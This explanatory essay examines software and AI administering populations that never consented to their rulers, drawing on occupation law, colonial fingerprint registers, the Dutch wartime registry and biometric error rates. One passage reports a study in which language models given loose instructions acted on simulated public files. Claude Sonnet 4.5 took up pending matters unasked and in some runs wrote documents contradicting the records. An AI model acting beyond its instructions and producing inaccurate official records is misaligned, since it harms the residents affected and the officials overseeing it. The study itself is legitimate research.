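# Automated administration of populations that did not consent to the power that governs them

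## Rule without consent, and what it means to automate it

Armies, colonial governments, international missions and emergency regimes have often governed people who never authorised them to. Most of the work is routine, such as issuing identity papers, licensing traders, handing out food and deciding who may cross a line. Software increasingly does part of it. Automated administration is the use of software, from databases to AI agents, to make, recommend or carry out official decisions about people. The administering power is the state, army, international body or emergency authority that actually governs, and the governed population is the people who live under it without having authorised it.

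Some of the classic research on automated government comes from the Netherlands, where a person who gets a wrong decision from a computer can object, go to an administrative court, complain to a member of parliament and eventually help vote the government out. These remedies provide a lot of protection that is easy to overlook. If an administering power runs the same software on people who have none of them, those people are in a much weaker position.

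### Four settings

In law, a territory is under military occupation when a hostile army has actual authority over it. Israel's army has held the West Bank since 1967, with the Palestinian Authority running part of the civil administration since the 1990s. Under colonial rule, a state governs a territory as its possession without giving the inhabitants an equal part in its politics, as Britain governed India through a viceroy until 1947. In an international transitional administration, an outside body governs temporarily, usually after a war, as the United Nations did in Kosovo from June 1999. Under emergency government, a state's own authorities rule after suspending the ordinary procedures that authorise them to govern, as Indira Gandhi's government did in India between 1975 and 1977, when it jailed opponents without trial and postponed a national election.

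UNMIK's *Regulation No. 1999/1* (1999), the UN mission's first regulation in Kosovo, formally gave one official, the Special Representative of the Secretary-General, all legislative and executive authority and the administration of the courts. He could appoint or remove anyone in the civil administration, including judges. He signed the regulation on 25 July and backdated it to 10 June. The mission issued its laws in Albanian, Serbian and English, but the English version prevailed where they differed, and most residents could not read it.

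A newer administration of this type existed mostly on paper as of July 2026. *Who Will Govern Gaza?* (Bouri, 2026) describes a plan that puts a US-led Board of Peace over a committee of fifteen Palestinian technocrats, who are to run daily affairs. Many of them come from Gaza or have family there, but nobody in Gaza elected them. On 6 July 2026 Hamas dissolved its governing body to make way for the committee (Naharnet, *Hamas dissolves Gaza governing body, Palestinian technocratic committee 'ready to govern'*, 2026). The committee was still outside Gaza that day, as it had been since its foundation, reportedly because Israel obstructed its entry (Xinhua, *Palestinian technocratic committee says ready to govern*, 2026).

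The four settings differ in where the line of authorisation breaks. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes that line in a parliamentary state as running from civil servant to minister to parliament to electorate. Under occupation and colonial rule, the line may be intact but end in an electorate that excludes the people being governed. Palestinians in the West Bank cannot vote for the Israeli parliament, to which the army's minister answers. Military courts try them for security offences, and if they petition Israel's Supreme Court, they are petitioning the occupier's court. In the last years of British rule, Indians elected provincial legislatures on a limited franchise, but they could not vote out the viceroy, and the final court of appeal sat in London.

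In Kosovo, the Special Representative answered to the Secretary-General and the Security Council, not to an electorate. Residents voted for an assembly from 2001 onwards, but it could not dismiss him. Emergency government differs again, because the rulers are normally accountable to the population and have suspended that accountability for a time. They can suspend even basic legal protections: India's Supreme Court held in 1976 that detainees could not challenge their detention while the emergency order stood. Yet when Indira Gandhi finally called an election in 1977, voters removed her from office. People under occupation or colonial rule have no such election to wait for unless the ruler leaves.

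The rulers' purposes differ too. An occupier holds land taken from an enemy, and the law of occupation treats its stay as temporary. Colonial governments mostly meant to remain. The UN went into Kosovo with a mandate to protect human rights and hand power over to local institutions, and many Kosovo Albanians welcomed it as the end of Serbian rule. Such gratitude is real, but people can feel it without ever having been able to refuse the rule they live under.

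### Consent, legitimacy and accountability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the consent requirement to the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who wrote that no one could be "subjected to the political power of another without his own consent". Locke allowed consent to be tacit as well as express. But if staying at home and keeping the peace counts as consent, then people living quietly under occupation have consented. Engin and colleagues set a stricter condition: people must have the practical capacity to understand and shape the arrangements that govern them, and without it there is only "the appearance of consent produced by the absence of alternatives". The stricter condition is more useful here. A woman who signs a data form because she cannot otherwise get a ration card has authorised very little. Consent here means authorisation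 by people who could have withheld it and can take it back.

Legitimacy has two senses, and many arguments are confused because they mix the two. A ruler has perceived legitimacy when the governed believe it has the right to rule. The sociologist Max Weber used the word in this sense. He thought people might believe in a regime because it was old, because they had faith in its leaders, or because they trusted its legality, and that such belief made an order more stable than self-interest or habit could. A ruler has normative legitimacy when it has the right to rule, whether or not anyone believes it. Philosophers also speak of de facto authority, which a ruler has when it claims the right to rule and enough people go along. Administering powers often have at least de facto authority. A permit office that replies in four minutes instead of four weeks might well raise perceived legitimacy,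 but its effect on the right to rule depends on whether good service can ever stand in for consent, which philosophers dispute.

Accountability, following Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, is a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Bovens argues that without possible consequences an official is merely supplying information, so publishing a policy is not enough. He traces the word's history back to 1085, when William I, who had conquered England nineteen years earlier, required property holders to render a count of what they possessed. Royal agents listed it in the Domesday Books, and the landowners swore oaths of loyalty. Subjects accounted to their conqueror, and only much later did the word come to mean that rulers account to their subjects. A population database held by an unauthorised ruler likewise makes subjects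 account to the ruler.

Kosovo is a test of the modern meaning. In 2000 the UN mission set up an Ombudsperson who could investigate its abuses and recommend remedies but could not issue a binding decision. By 2004 outside critics were pressing for more, and there were three proposals: extend the European Court of Human Rights to Kosovo, create a human rights court there, or appoint an advisory panel. UN lawyers chose the panel, which the Human Rights Advisory Panel (2016) called the minimal option in its final report. It held its first session in November 2007, more than eight years after the UN took over. Bovens counts ombudsmen as accountability bodies even though most cannot enforce anything, because a parliament can take up their findings and press the minister to act. No parliament in Kosovo could do that to the Special Representative.

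### Degrees of automation

Software can take over part or all of an official decision. It can store records that officials consult, produce scores that they consider, apply rules to make decisions that stand unless someone intervenes, or, as an AI agent, handle a case from start to finish.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers took over decisions about Dutch student grants. Officials in the old grants department knew their students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were getting on. They had enormous leeway and did not always use it well. Girls got less because they could sew their own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that the student could pay for his own education. In the mid-1960s computers began storing the data and printing the officials' decisions. Automating one step forced the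 agency to standardise the step before it, so the officials' leeway kept shrinking, and by the early 1980s they were in practice pressing a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the case only if the student formally objected.

Automated administration is now routine. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and settle about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. Officials handle the remaining cases, some because the software flagged them as possible fraud. Human attention thus goes to people who complain or come under suspicion. Discretion remains, but programmers now exercise it when they decide what a vague word in the law will mean in code.

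When software only produces a score, a person still decides, at least formally. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a statistical model trained on old child-welfare records rates families from 1 to 20 for risk of abuse or neglect. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a "glass-box" system, meaning that the software learned its rules from data but experts can still read them. The paper's other types are hand-coded rules, "black-box" models that even experts cannot read, general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, and agents. How readable a system is does not determine how much it decides. The Dutch grants software used plain hand-coded rules and removed nearly every official, while an unreadable model may only advise.

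Scores also make it possible to automate rules that require judgement. Bovens and Zouridis point out that laws in if/then form are easier to put into software than laws that tell an official to weigh interests. "Refuse the permit if the applicant is a security risk" has an if/then form, but deciding who is a security risk takes judgement. A score replaces that judgement with a number, so software can refuse the permit whenever the number crosses a set threshold.

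Rystrøm and colleagues argue that oversight of agents has to move from checking outputs afterwards to watching the process while it runs, because an agent takes a sequence of actions and responsibility is hard to pin to any one of them. Agents also bring back discretion, which the software now exercises. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, gave ten language models simulated public-service files, such as a city's participatory budget, with more and less open instructions. Told to do as they liked or to decide for themselves, the models read the records in 96.9% of runs and produced something in only 18.7%. Asked for a summary of the files, they produced something in 86% of runs but read the subject records in only half. Told to look at the files and see what needed doing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took up a pending matter in 87% of its runs, and in 35% it wrote a document that contradicted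 the records. Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier and several are small, so the rates are a poor guide to current ability. The differences between models are more informative, because an office that gives a loose instruction leaves the choice of what to do to whichever model it bought.

### One resident, five steps

Administration of a population by software tends to proceed in five steps, from registration to scoring, decision, enforcement and review. In a hypothetical territory, a welder named Mira wants a permit to work at a shipyard on the far side of a checkpoint.

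Mira registers because she needs a card to travel and collect food. A machine scans her fingerprints and face, and a clerk enters her address and the names of everyone in her household. A registrar with a ledger used to do this job. He could accept a neighbour's word in place of a birth certificate lost in the fighting, though he might have demanded a bribe to do so. The clerk's form has no place to record a neighbour's testimony.

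Next, software computes a risk score from her address, household, past crossings and other agencies' records. Soldiers once detained her brother-in-law for a week and released him without charge. He moved out two years ago, but the database still lists him at her address, so her score rises and the software flags her record, which triggers a check, a refusal or an arrest. When district officers read such files, a lazy one would have reached the same result, but a good one might have sent someone to ask whether he still lived there.

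Mira applies for the permit and is refused under a rule that excludes any applicant with a flag. The only reason on the notice is "security grounds". A permit officer with some discretion used to handle these applications, and the shipyard's foreman could have gone to see him. If the administering power had used an AI agent, the agent might have read the file, queried the shipyard, drafted the refusal and closed the case in a few minutes, and it would be hard to say when anyone had refused her.

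Automated enforcement hardly needs a human decision. A turnstile reads a woman's card and stays shut. A soldier at a barrier could once have let her through anyway, or turned her back even though her papers were in order.

Dutch students who sought review still met a human being, and review could go against the software. An administrative court rejected the way the grants software had translated the rules on travel expenses. Mira can file an objection too, but it goes to an official who has several hundred others that day and sees the same address, the same score and a button marked "confirm". Engin and colleagues call this nominal oversight, and they add that having one AI system check another adds a step without bringing the decision to a person who bears responsibility. Democracies also fail at this. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government gradually removed human review from automated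 debt notices and sent out hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts. It took a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, to establish who was accountable. Mira's government might not set up such an inquiry, and she has no vote with which to press for one. The refusal also goes onto her record, where it can count against her the next time she is scored.

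## What the law requires of an occupying power

Treaty law regulates military occupation in more detail than any other kind of rule without consent. Most of that law is in two texts that predate modern computing: the Hague Regulations of 1907, a code for war on land, and the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects civilians and supplements the Hague rules. In October 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body most closely tied to the Geneva Conventions, published an updated, non-binding commentary on the Fourth Convention. *Protecting civilians in good faith* (Henckaerts, 2025) reports that the commentary took five years and draws on seven decades of practice and case law. Just Security's *Technology and the ICRC's GC IV 2025 Commentary* explains that the ICRC discusses new tools under each existing rule rather than in a separate chapter, on the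 principle that the existing rules already govern them.

Some administering powers fall outside these rules. Robert Kolb, a law professor at Geneva, notes in the Lieber Institute's *Of Evolving Belligerent Occupation Law* (2026) that administration under a UN mandate is governed by the Security Council's resolutions, and that occupation law applies at most by analogy. Kosovo was administered this way. An emergency government relies on derogation, the formal suspension of some of its human rights obligations.

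### When a territory counts as occupied

Under Article 42 of the Hague Regulations, a territory is occupied when it is "actually placed under the authority of the hostile army", and only as far as that authority extends. Proclaiming an occupation is not enough, and lawyers have traditionally looked for soldiers on the ground. That test is harder to apply when the army leaves but its state still runs the population register and its servers still decide whose card opens the turnstiles at the border.

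The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, considered a similar situation in a July 2024 advisory opinion on the Palestinian territories. It held that occupation depends on whether authority "has been established and can be exercised", and that troops need not be present at all times. A state that withdraws still has obligations to the extent that it can exercise, and does exercise, elements of authority in place of the local government. In a 2025 opinion, the Court recalled that Israel had been in this position in Gaza after it withdrew in 2005. Before October 2023, Israel controlled the borders, restricted the movement of people and goods, and collected import and export taxes, and its duties matched the degree of its control. By that reasoning, Mira's former occupier would still owe her a lawful decision at the border, but would probably not have to provide a working school.

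Kolb, writing for the Lieber Institute, concludes that there are now two kinds of occupation. One requires troops and triggers the whole body of occupation law. The other arises when a state controls particular activities, such as a border crossing, and triggers only the rules for those activities, which makes the law somewhat less certain. He also holds that an occupier cannot restore order and provide for civilian life remotely. That seems right for breaking up a street fight, but one of his examples is keeping records, and a state can now keep a territory's records, pay its pensions and refuse its residents permits from another country. As more government is done remotely, it makes less sense to treat the presence of soldiers as the test of who governs.

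### Keeping order under someone else's law

Article 43 of the Hague Regulations obliges the occupier to do what it can to restore and ensure public order and safety, while respecting the country's existing laws "unless absolutely prevented". It does not require a human to make any particular decision, so a permit office run by software is not unlawful for that reason alone. The duty to respect existing law is harder to meet. If pre-war law entitles anyone refused a permit to a hearing and written reasons, an army that installs software which gives no hearing and prints "security grounds" has changed that law, even without issuing a decree. To justify the change, the army would have to show that the old law made its task impossible, and showing that the software is faster would not be enough.

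Article 64 of the Geneva Convention gives the occupier somewhat more room by letting it make new rules that are essential to orderly government, to its own security or to its duties under the Convention. El Johari, in *Israel's use of Military AI-systems in the occupied territories of Palestine*, accepts that such rules may restrict privacy, within strict limits and for legitimate purposes. But software can introduce rules without anyone noticing, and an occupied population, unlike Dutch students, may have no independent court that can correct the code.

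Article 53 of the Fourth Geneva Convention also forbids an occupier to destroy property unless military operations absolutely require it, and the ICRC's commentary now reads "property" as including data. On that view, an army that moved a land registry to its own system and wiped the original would breach the article. A Just Security article on the commentary calls this reading reasonable but premature, because the ICRC supported it mainly with its own publications and state practice would carry more weight.

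### Rights that nobody can sign away

Protected persons are civilians in the hands of a power of which they are not nationals. Under Article 8 of the Convention, they "may in no circumstances renounce" the rights it gives them, even in part, so a waiver they sign under an army's control does not remove those rights.

If Mira ticks a box to accept registration and to treat the system's decision as final, she does not waive any of her rights. Registering her may still be legal, but the occupier needs a ground other than her consent, such as public order or security. Zwanenburg (2026), in *Legal Issues Arising from the Military Use of AI-Supported Biometrics*, also doubts that consent is genuine when people must enrol to receive humanitarian aid. Under European data protection law, consent given to a public authority is similarly doubtful when there is a clear imbalance of power, although that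 law does not in principle extend to military operations.

Under Article 47 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, no change in a territory's institutions, agreement between its authorities and the occupier, or annexation can deprive protected persons of the Convention's benefits. If a local ministry agrees to share its register, or to run the occupier's scoring software under its own logo, residents keep all their rights under the Convention. This is true whether a clerk or a program makes the decision.

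### Conscience and appeal

Article 54 of the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids the occupying power to punish, coerce or change the status of local officials and judges who abstain from their duties for reasons of conscience. The drafters plainly expected an occupier to govern through local people, some of whom would refuse. If a registry clerk refuses on those grounds to compile lists of households, the army may dismiss her but may not jail her for it. It may also replace her with software, because the article preserves its power to remove officials. Article 54's protection of conscience does not extend to software, and the Convention has no rule for an AI system whose developer built it to refuse unlawful instructions.

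Article 78 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which governs internment (detention without criminal trial), assumes human judgement. It allows internment only when the occupying power considers it necessary "for imperative reasons of security". The power must follow a regular procedure with a right of appeal, and decide appeals with the least possible delay. If it upholds the detention, a competent body must review the case periodically, if possible every six months.

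Suppose Mira's score crosses a second, higher threshold and the software prints an order to intern her. Article 78 allows internment if the occupying power "considers it necessary", which is hard to reconcile with an order triggered by a score alone. At a minimum, somebody has to form a view about Mira herself. Her appeal has to address the actual reason for the order, which is the outdated address recorded for her brother-in-law, and she cannot contest a notice that says only "security grounds". Periodic review is the easiest safeguard to fake. Software could score her again every night, instead of every six months as the Convention suggests, and use the same outdated address each time. Article 78 does not prevent software from helping to prepare the file or recommending release, however.

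The Fourth Geneva Convention gives residents of occupied territory a right to appeal against internment or a forced change of residence, but not against the decisions software makes most often, such as refusing a work permit or keeping a turnstile shut. To challenge those, they have to rely on human rights law and the general standards of Article 27.

### Whether an occupier may scan everyone

Article 27 entitles protected persons to humane treatment and to respect for their persons, honour and family rights. It also forbids adverse distinction based in particular on race, religion or political opinion. A program can breach this unintentionally, for example by adding points for an address in a district where nearly everyone belongs to one faith. But the article also lets the parties take "measures of control and security" made necessary by the war. Occupiers took such measures long before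 1949. *Biometric Surveillance and the Law of Occupation* (Lillieroth Charalambous, 2026) reports that Union forces in the American Civil War required travel passes and intercepted letters.

It is disputed whether this clause covers the biometrics of a whole population. Biometrics is the automated recognition of people by traits such as face, fingerprint or iris. Rohan Talbot's "Automating occupation" (International Review of the Red Cross, 2021) considered this question for Israel's facial recognition systems in the occupied Palestinian territory. El Johari later examined one of these systems, Blue Wolf. According to the reports El Johari relies on, it adds the faces of Palestinians in the West Bank and East Jerusalem to a database that soldiers can search with a phone app.

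The case for the legality of biometrics begins with the absence of any express ban. In *Know Thy Enemy*, Zwanenburg (2021) finds that the rules on registering captured people neither require biometrics nor expressly forbid it, and that biometrics would serve the rules' purpose of making sure that nobody disappears. His 2026 article adds that the law of war allows parties to collect information on the enemy's population and sometimes obliges them to. Another argument is that biometrics can identify enemy fighters. In the summer of 2012, an American platoon in the Afghan village of Sarenzai stopped a man whom nobody recognised. A handheld device matched his fingerprints to stored data and identified him as the second most wanted Taliban in southern Afghanistan. The legal scholar Leah West, whom Zwanenburg cites, argues that facial recognition can significantly reduce civilian casualties. On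 that basis, one can argue that the law may require an army that has the technology to use it.

But the Sarenzai match worked because the man's fingerprints were already on file, so the security argument for collecting biometrics is hard to limit. William Buhrow, a writer on military biometrics, wants forces to enrol people at every possible point of contact with the local population. American forces collected three million fingerprints in Iraq. If the chance of a future match justifies scanning a bomb suspect, it justifies scanning a schoolgirl just as well. A match at a checkpoint can confirm to a soldier that this is Mira, but, as Zwanenburg points out, biometrics cannot by itself establish a person's legal status.

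Critics rely mostly on proportionality. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state that interferes with privacy needs a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, and the interference must be necessary and proportionate. El Johari argues that a broad measure does not pass this test merely because it produces a few relevant results, and that the state must choose the least intrusive means that works. Under the ICRC's new commentary, a detaining power must likewise keep its collection of detainees' biometric data proportionate to a legitimate purpose and protect the data according to its sensitivity. An occupier normally has more reason to control internees than people living at home, so a looser standard for people at home is hard to justify. The ICRC has not explicitly drawn that conclusion, though, and an army's lawyer could answer that detention and public order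 have separate rules.

Most of the dispute comes from two disagreements. The first is whether human rights law applies in occupied territory. Israel has long denied that it does, but the Court reaffirmed in 2024 that human rights protection continues under occupation. The second is whether the occupier must justify collecting each person's data or only the scheme as a whole. If only the scheme needs justification, nearly any register passes, because nearly any register will catch someone.

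West argues that a state's privacy obligations shrink during intense violence to little more than the law of war provides, and grow again as violence falls. Zwanenburg adds that an army which collects someone's biometric data to check it against a database should not routinely store it. There is therefore a good case under Article 27 for a checkpoint that compares faces with a list of wanted people and deletes those that do not match. The case for a permanent file on every resident is much weaker, especially decades after the war that supposedly made it necessary. Stored data also remains dangerous after the army that collected it leaves. Zwanenburg (2021) notes in *Biometrics and International Humanitarian Law* that reports emerged in August 2021 that the Taliban had obtained American biometric devices.

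### Whether an unlawful occupier may administer at all

Israel has often maintained that the Fourth Geneva Convention does not bind it in the Palestinian territories, though it offers to respect the Convention's "humanitarian provisions" voluntarily. According to El Johari, Israel argues that occupation law applies only to territory that previously had a lawful sovereign, and that the West Bank and Gaza had none. The Security Council, the General Assembly and the International Court of Justice have all rejected this argument, and Israel's own High Court treats the Hague Regulations as customary law binding on every state.

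In the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion of July 2024, fourteen of the fifteen judges agreed that Israel had violated the Palestinians' right to self-determination and was annexing at least parts of the occupied territory. Eleven held that Israel's continued presence there was therefore unlawful and that it had to leave as rapidly as possible. According to *The Notion of an Illegal Occupation in the ICJ's Palestine Advisory Opinion* (Milanovic 2025), the majority applied the law on the use of force together with the right to self-determination, and found a "sustained abuse" of the occupier's position through annexation, an assertion of permanent control and the continued frustration of self-determination. The majority did not find that the occupation had broken the law of occupation by lasting too long.

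Judges Tomka, Abraham and Aurescu agreed that Israel's policies were unlawful, but thought the Court had not explained why the occupation itself therefore had to end. Milanovic supports the conclusion but finds the reasoning opaque, largely because the Court never discusses self-defence, the only justification Israel could have offered. He contrasts two easier cases. Russia's occupation of Ukrainian territory was illegal from the first day, while Ukraine's hold on part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024 and 2025 was lawful because Ukraine was defending itself.

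The Court held that humanitarian law and human rights law bind an occupying power for as long as it remains, whether or not its presence is lawful. Otherwise, civilians would lose their protection because of their ruler's wrongdoing. These duties do not give the occupier permission to rule. Milanovic uses the example of Russia interning someone in occupied Ukraine for imperative reasons of security. The internment can comply with the Geneva Convention but would still be unlawful under the rules on the use of force, as would anything else done to maintain the occupation. An administrator's order can therefore be lawful under one body of law and unlawful under another.

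On a stricter view, nobody acquires rights through a wrong, so an unlawful occupier has obligations but no authority. Applied literally, this would hurt the people whose rights it is meant to uphold, since parents in the territory need birth certificates that someone will recognise. In 1971 the Court held South Africa's presence in Namibia illegal and its official acts there invalid, but made an exception for acts such as the registration of births, deaths and marriages, whose effects others could ignore only to the inhabitants' detriment. By that test, a birth certificate from an occupier's database should be valid, but a security flag in the same database should not. Both may well be tied to one identity number, which makes them harder to separate than paper records were.

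### The duty to govern well

Article 43 creates a dilemma for the occupier, and automation makes it worse. Residents need pensions, clinics, land records and permits whether or not the occupation is lawful, and an occupier that neglects these needs breaks the law. But the better it meets them, the harder it becomes to replace. If its system pays every pension on time, local officials stop doing the work, and after some years nobody outside the occupier's own ministries may know how to do it. Even if the occupier did not plan this, it can then point to the risk of chaos as a reason to stay.

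The treaties do not resolve the matter, although they treat occupation as temporary and the Court counted an assertion of permanent control as part of the abuse. A reasonable test for any new system is whether the territory's own administration could run it the day after the troops left. A pension database could pass if it sat on servers in the territory, followed local law and had documentation in the local language, and if local staff had the passwords. If the same database were hosted in the occupier's capital on a ten-year contract, pensions would arrive just as promptly, but the ministry in the territory would still not have the records when the contract ended.

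## Registering the population

A district officer posted from another continent cannot tell residents apart, but he must identify them to issue permits, hand out rations or arrest the right man. Registration makes this possible. Officials enrol people by recording their names, addresses and relatives, and give each person a unique number so that two offices can tell when their files concern the same woman. They also store a trace of the body, such as a fingerprint or photograph, and issue a card that the holder must show on demand. Officials can then search the records using a face or a print to find the file of someone whose name they don't know.

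Before computers, search was the hardest step. Colonial police in Bengal found a way to do it by hand.

### Fingerprints and passes

In 1858 William Herschel, a British official in Bengal, had a road contractor press his inked hand onto a contract so that the man could not later deny signing it. Herschel (1916) describes this and his later experiments up to 1877–78, by which time he was taking prints from pensioners, prisoners and people registering deeds. In each case the clerk already had a name and only had to compare two prints. If a man gave a false name, the clerk would have had to search the whole collection to identify him.

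Edward Henry, inspector-general of the Bengal police, removed that obstacle with the help of two Indian officers, Azizul Haque and Chandra Bose. Their method sorted sets of ten prints by pattern. Each finger either has a whorl or does not, and ten yes-or-no answers give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, groups. A clerk could work out the group from the prints alone and search only that group. As Times Higher Education's *A handy detection method at tips of imperial fingers* recounts, fingerprints helped secure a conviction in a Bengal murder trial in 1897, and Britain adopted the system for its own criminals in 1902. Down To Earth's *Sense of self* reports that 345 criminals were identified in Bengal during 1898. Herschel dedicated his book to Henry for having fashioned "a weapon of penetrating certainty".

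The Bengal police mostly kept the prints of convicts, but governments in southern and eastern Africa began to fingerprint people who had committed no crime. *Biometric State* (Breckenridge, 2014) traces this practice through a century of South African history, from Henry's work on the goldfields around Johannesburg to the pass system of apartheid. Around the time of Henry's work, Indian residents of the Transvaal organised protests against registration. Under apartheid, the photographer Ernest Cole recorded applicants queuing for passes from 5:30 in the morning, because latecomers might not get in and anyone without a pass risked arrest.

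Kenya's version tied fingerprints to employment. A 1915 law, which the colonial government enforced only after the First World War, required African men aged sixteen and over to register, and by 1920 a man who left his reserve had to carry a certificate with his fingerprints, the kipande. Atellah (2019), in *Toa Kitambulisho! Evolution of Registration of Persons in Kenya*, describes it as an instrument for controlling the recruitment of African men into colonial labour. Employers signed the kipande when a man left, so the police could pursue a worker who had left without a signature. Weitzberg (2020), in *Biometrics, Race Making, and White Exceptionalism*, notes that the authorities never registered the whole population, and that some historians have overstated how well the scheme worked. Kenyans still hated it. African associations protested from the early 1920s, and in 1932 Jomo Kenyatta,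 later the country's first president, wrote that the rules made Africans "strangers in their own land".

In the late 1940s the government gave way and replaced the kipande with a register of everybody, Europeans included. White settlers then protested about having to give their fingerprints. The reform applied the same rule to everyone, but on Weitzberg's account it also made it more normal to fingerprint an entire population. Breckenridge argues that most, though not all, of the authoritarian effects of universal, central fingerprinting will persist under automation unless people pay special attention to them. Automation also allows far more searches, since a clerk with drawers of cards could look up only a few suspects a day, while software can look up everyone who walks past a camera.

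### Searching two million faces

When Mira, the welder, puts her card on a reader, software compares her face with the one photograph stored under her number. If she has no card, or the soldier does not trust it, the software has to compare her face with everyone's on file, which is much more prone to error. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, from NIST, the US standards institute that runs the main public tests of biometric software, defines the false match rate as how often images of two different people score at or above a set threshold. At a rate of one in a million, a card check is quite safe.

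If the register holds 2 million faces and the person at the barrier is not among them, the software makes 2 million comparisons, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. On average, it returns two wrong people. The chance that it returns nobody is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^2,000,000, or about 0.135, so about 86% of such searches produce at least one false match. The 86% figure assumes that the comparisons are independent, though the average of two does not. NIST warns that some software breaks this assumption, either because it adjusts each score based on the others or because it searches an index without comparing every pair. Some of these programs keep the false alarm rate flat as the register grows.

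The same arithmetic applies at enrolment, when the office searches the register to check whether the newcomer is already in it under another name. By the time it has enrolled 2 million people, it has compared about 2 trillion pairs. At one false match in a million, that makes 2 million false matches, an average of one per resident, and each could lead a clerk to accuse someone of claiming two rations.

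Operators can avoid most false alarms by raising the threshold for a match. To get false alarms down to one search in a thousand, a register of 2 million needs a false match rate of about one in two billion. At a higher threshold the software misses more people who are on file, but with good images it now misses few. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of them at that false alarm rate. In August 2026 another supplier, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), came first in a NIST test against 12 million identities. It had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 submission.

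Fingerprint matching is more accurate still. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale* reports that IDEMIA's software missed 0.03% of people when using both index fingers. Biometric Update's *0% false negative for Dermalog in NIST FRIF identification flats evaluation* reports that the German company Dermalog missed no one when people pressed several fingers down together. An iris algorithm that NIST tested on a register of 500,000 people missed 0.6% using both eyes but 11% using only one, so results depend heavily on what the soldier at the barrier manages to capture.

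A false alarm rate of one in a thousand is good, but if cameras compare 50,000 passers-by a day with a list of wanted people, and almost none of them are on it, soldiers get about fifty wrong names a day. Police investigators often set no minimum similarity score and have the software return a fixed number of lookalikes. When the person they want is not on file, every face returned belongs to somebody else, and only further human work can clear them.

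The averages also hide large differences between groups. In one example from NIST, the operator sets the threshold so that two searches in a thousand produce a false alarm for eastern European women. The rate for East Asian women is about 200 times higher, or roughly two searches in five. Part of that gap arises because the test register held more than three times as many East Asian women, which gave more chances for a false match. Register size does not affect another algorithm, which compares one pair at a time, but its false match rate still ranged from about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 to one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that these errors occur even with excellent photographs, mainly because the faces are alike, and that a group's under-representation in the training images can contribute. The differences between groups are much smaller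 with some algorithms than with others.

These differences matter more under occupation than at an airport. False matches happen mostly between people of the same sex and region, and a register of a governed population consists largely of people from one region. The supplier may also have chosen its threshold using a different population. NIST advises testing the installed system and setting the threshold for the group with the worst false match rate, but an administering power will do so only if it cares about wrongly stopping people.

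### The registry the Germans found

Dutch towns had kept population registers since the nineteenth century, and by 1940 every resident had a personal card recording name, address, family and religion. Jacob Lentz, the civil servant who oversaw the registers, had also designed a compulsory identity card. The Dutch government rejected it in March 1940, arguing that it would treat every citizen as a potential criminal. Germany invaded two months later, and the occupiers adopted Lentz's card, which carried a photograph and a fingerprint and was very hard to forge. A central office in The Hague kept duplicate records.

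In January 1941 the German occupiers of the Netherlands ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. About 160,000 people did, some 140,000 of whom counted as fully Jewish under the German rules. Officials later stamped a J on their identity cards. Deportations began in July 1942. Jews who went into hiding needed false papers that would hold up when checked against the register.

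Forgers could not solve that problem, so the Amsterdam resistance attacked the register. On the night of 27 March 1943, a group led by the painter and writer Willem Arondeus and the sculptor Gerrit van der Veen entered the registry office disguised as policemen. They sedated the guards, carried them outside, emptied drawers of cards onto the floor and set off explosives. Sympathetic firemen came slowly and used as much water as they could. The raid destroyed only about 15% of the cards, and the duplicates in The Hague survived. The Germans caught most of the group and shot twelve of them that July, including Arondeus. By the time British bombers hit the office in The Hague in April 1944, the Germans had already deported most of the 107,000 Jews they took from the country.

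About three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died, against roughly 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. William Seltzer and Margo Anderson, in *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001), count the Dutch registration system among the reasons. It gave the police current addresses and made an assumed identity hard to keep up. But registration alone cannot explain the gap, because Belgium also had good municipal registers, and the Germans ordered Jews to register there and in occupied France in the autumn of 1940.

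The historians Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller attribute much of the difference in Jewish survival between the Netherlands, Belgium and France to how the Germans organised the deportations. In the Netherlands the German police ran them with few interruptions, while in France they depended on a French government and police whose cooperation faltered. Large networks for hiding people also formed too late in the Netherlands to help most of those at risk. In Belgium most Jews were recent immigrants without citizenship, who had less reason to trust an official letter. Marnix Croes and Peter Tammes found that survival also differed widely between Dutch municipalities, although all of them used the same registration system. They attribute some of the difference to how zealously the local German police hunted for people in hiding.

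The Dutch population registry probably raised the death toll a good deal, mostly by helping a determined police force work faster and by making it harder to hide. Nobody can quantify its share of the deaths. The Dutch government refused to introduce an identity card in 1940, but this protected people only until the government fell. The registry already held entries on religion, which officials had collected for ordinary purposes.

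### Records that change hands

In Afghanistan, records passed from a departing power to its enemies. The handheld scanners that the Taliban obtained in August 2021 were probably less dangerous than the larger system that Afghan ministries had used to pay soldiers and police, since a handheld device stores only part of a database. MIT Technology Review reported that month that the larger system held about half a million records, each including the names of the recruit's relatives and of the elders who had vouched for the recruit. The system was meant to stop commanders from drawing pay for soldiers who did not exist, but a hostile successor could use the same records to find recruits' families.

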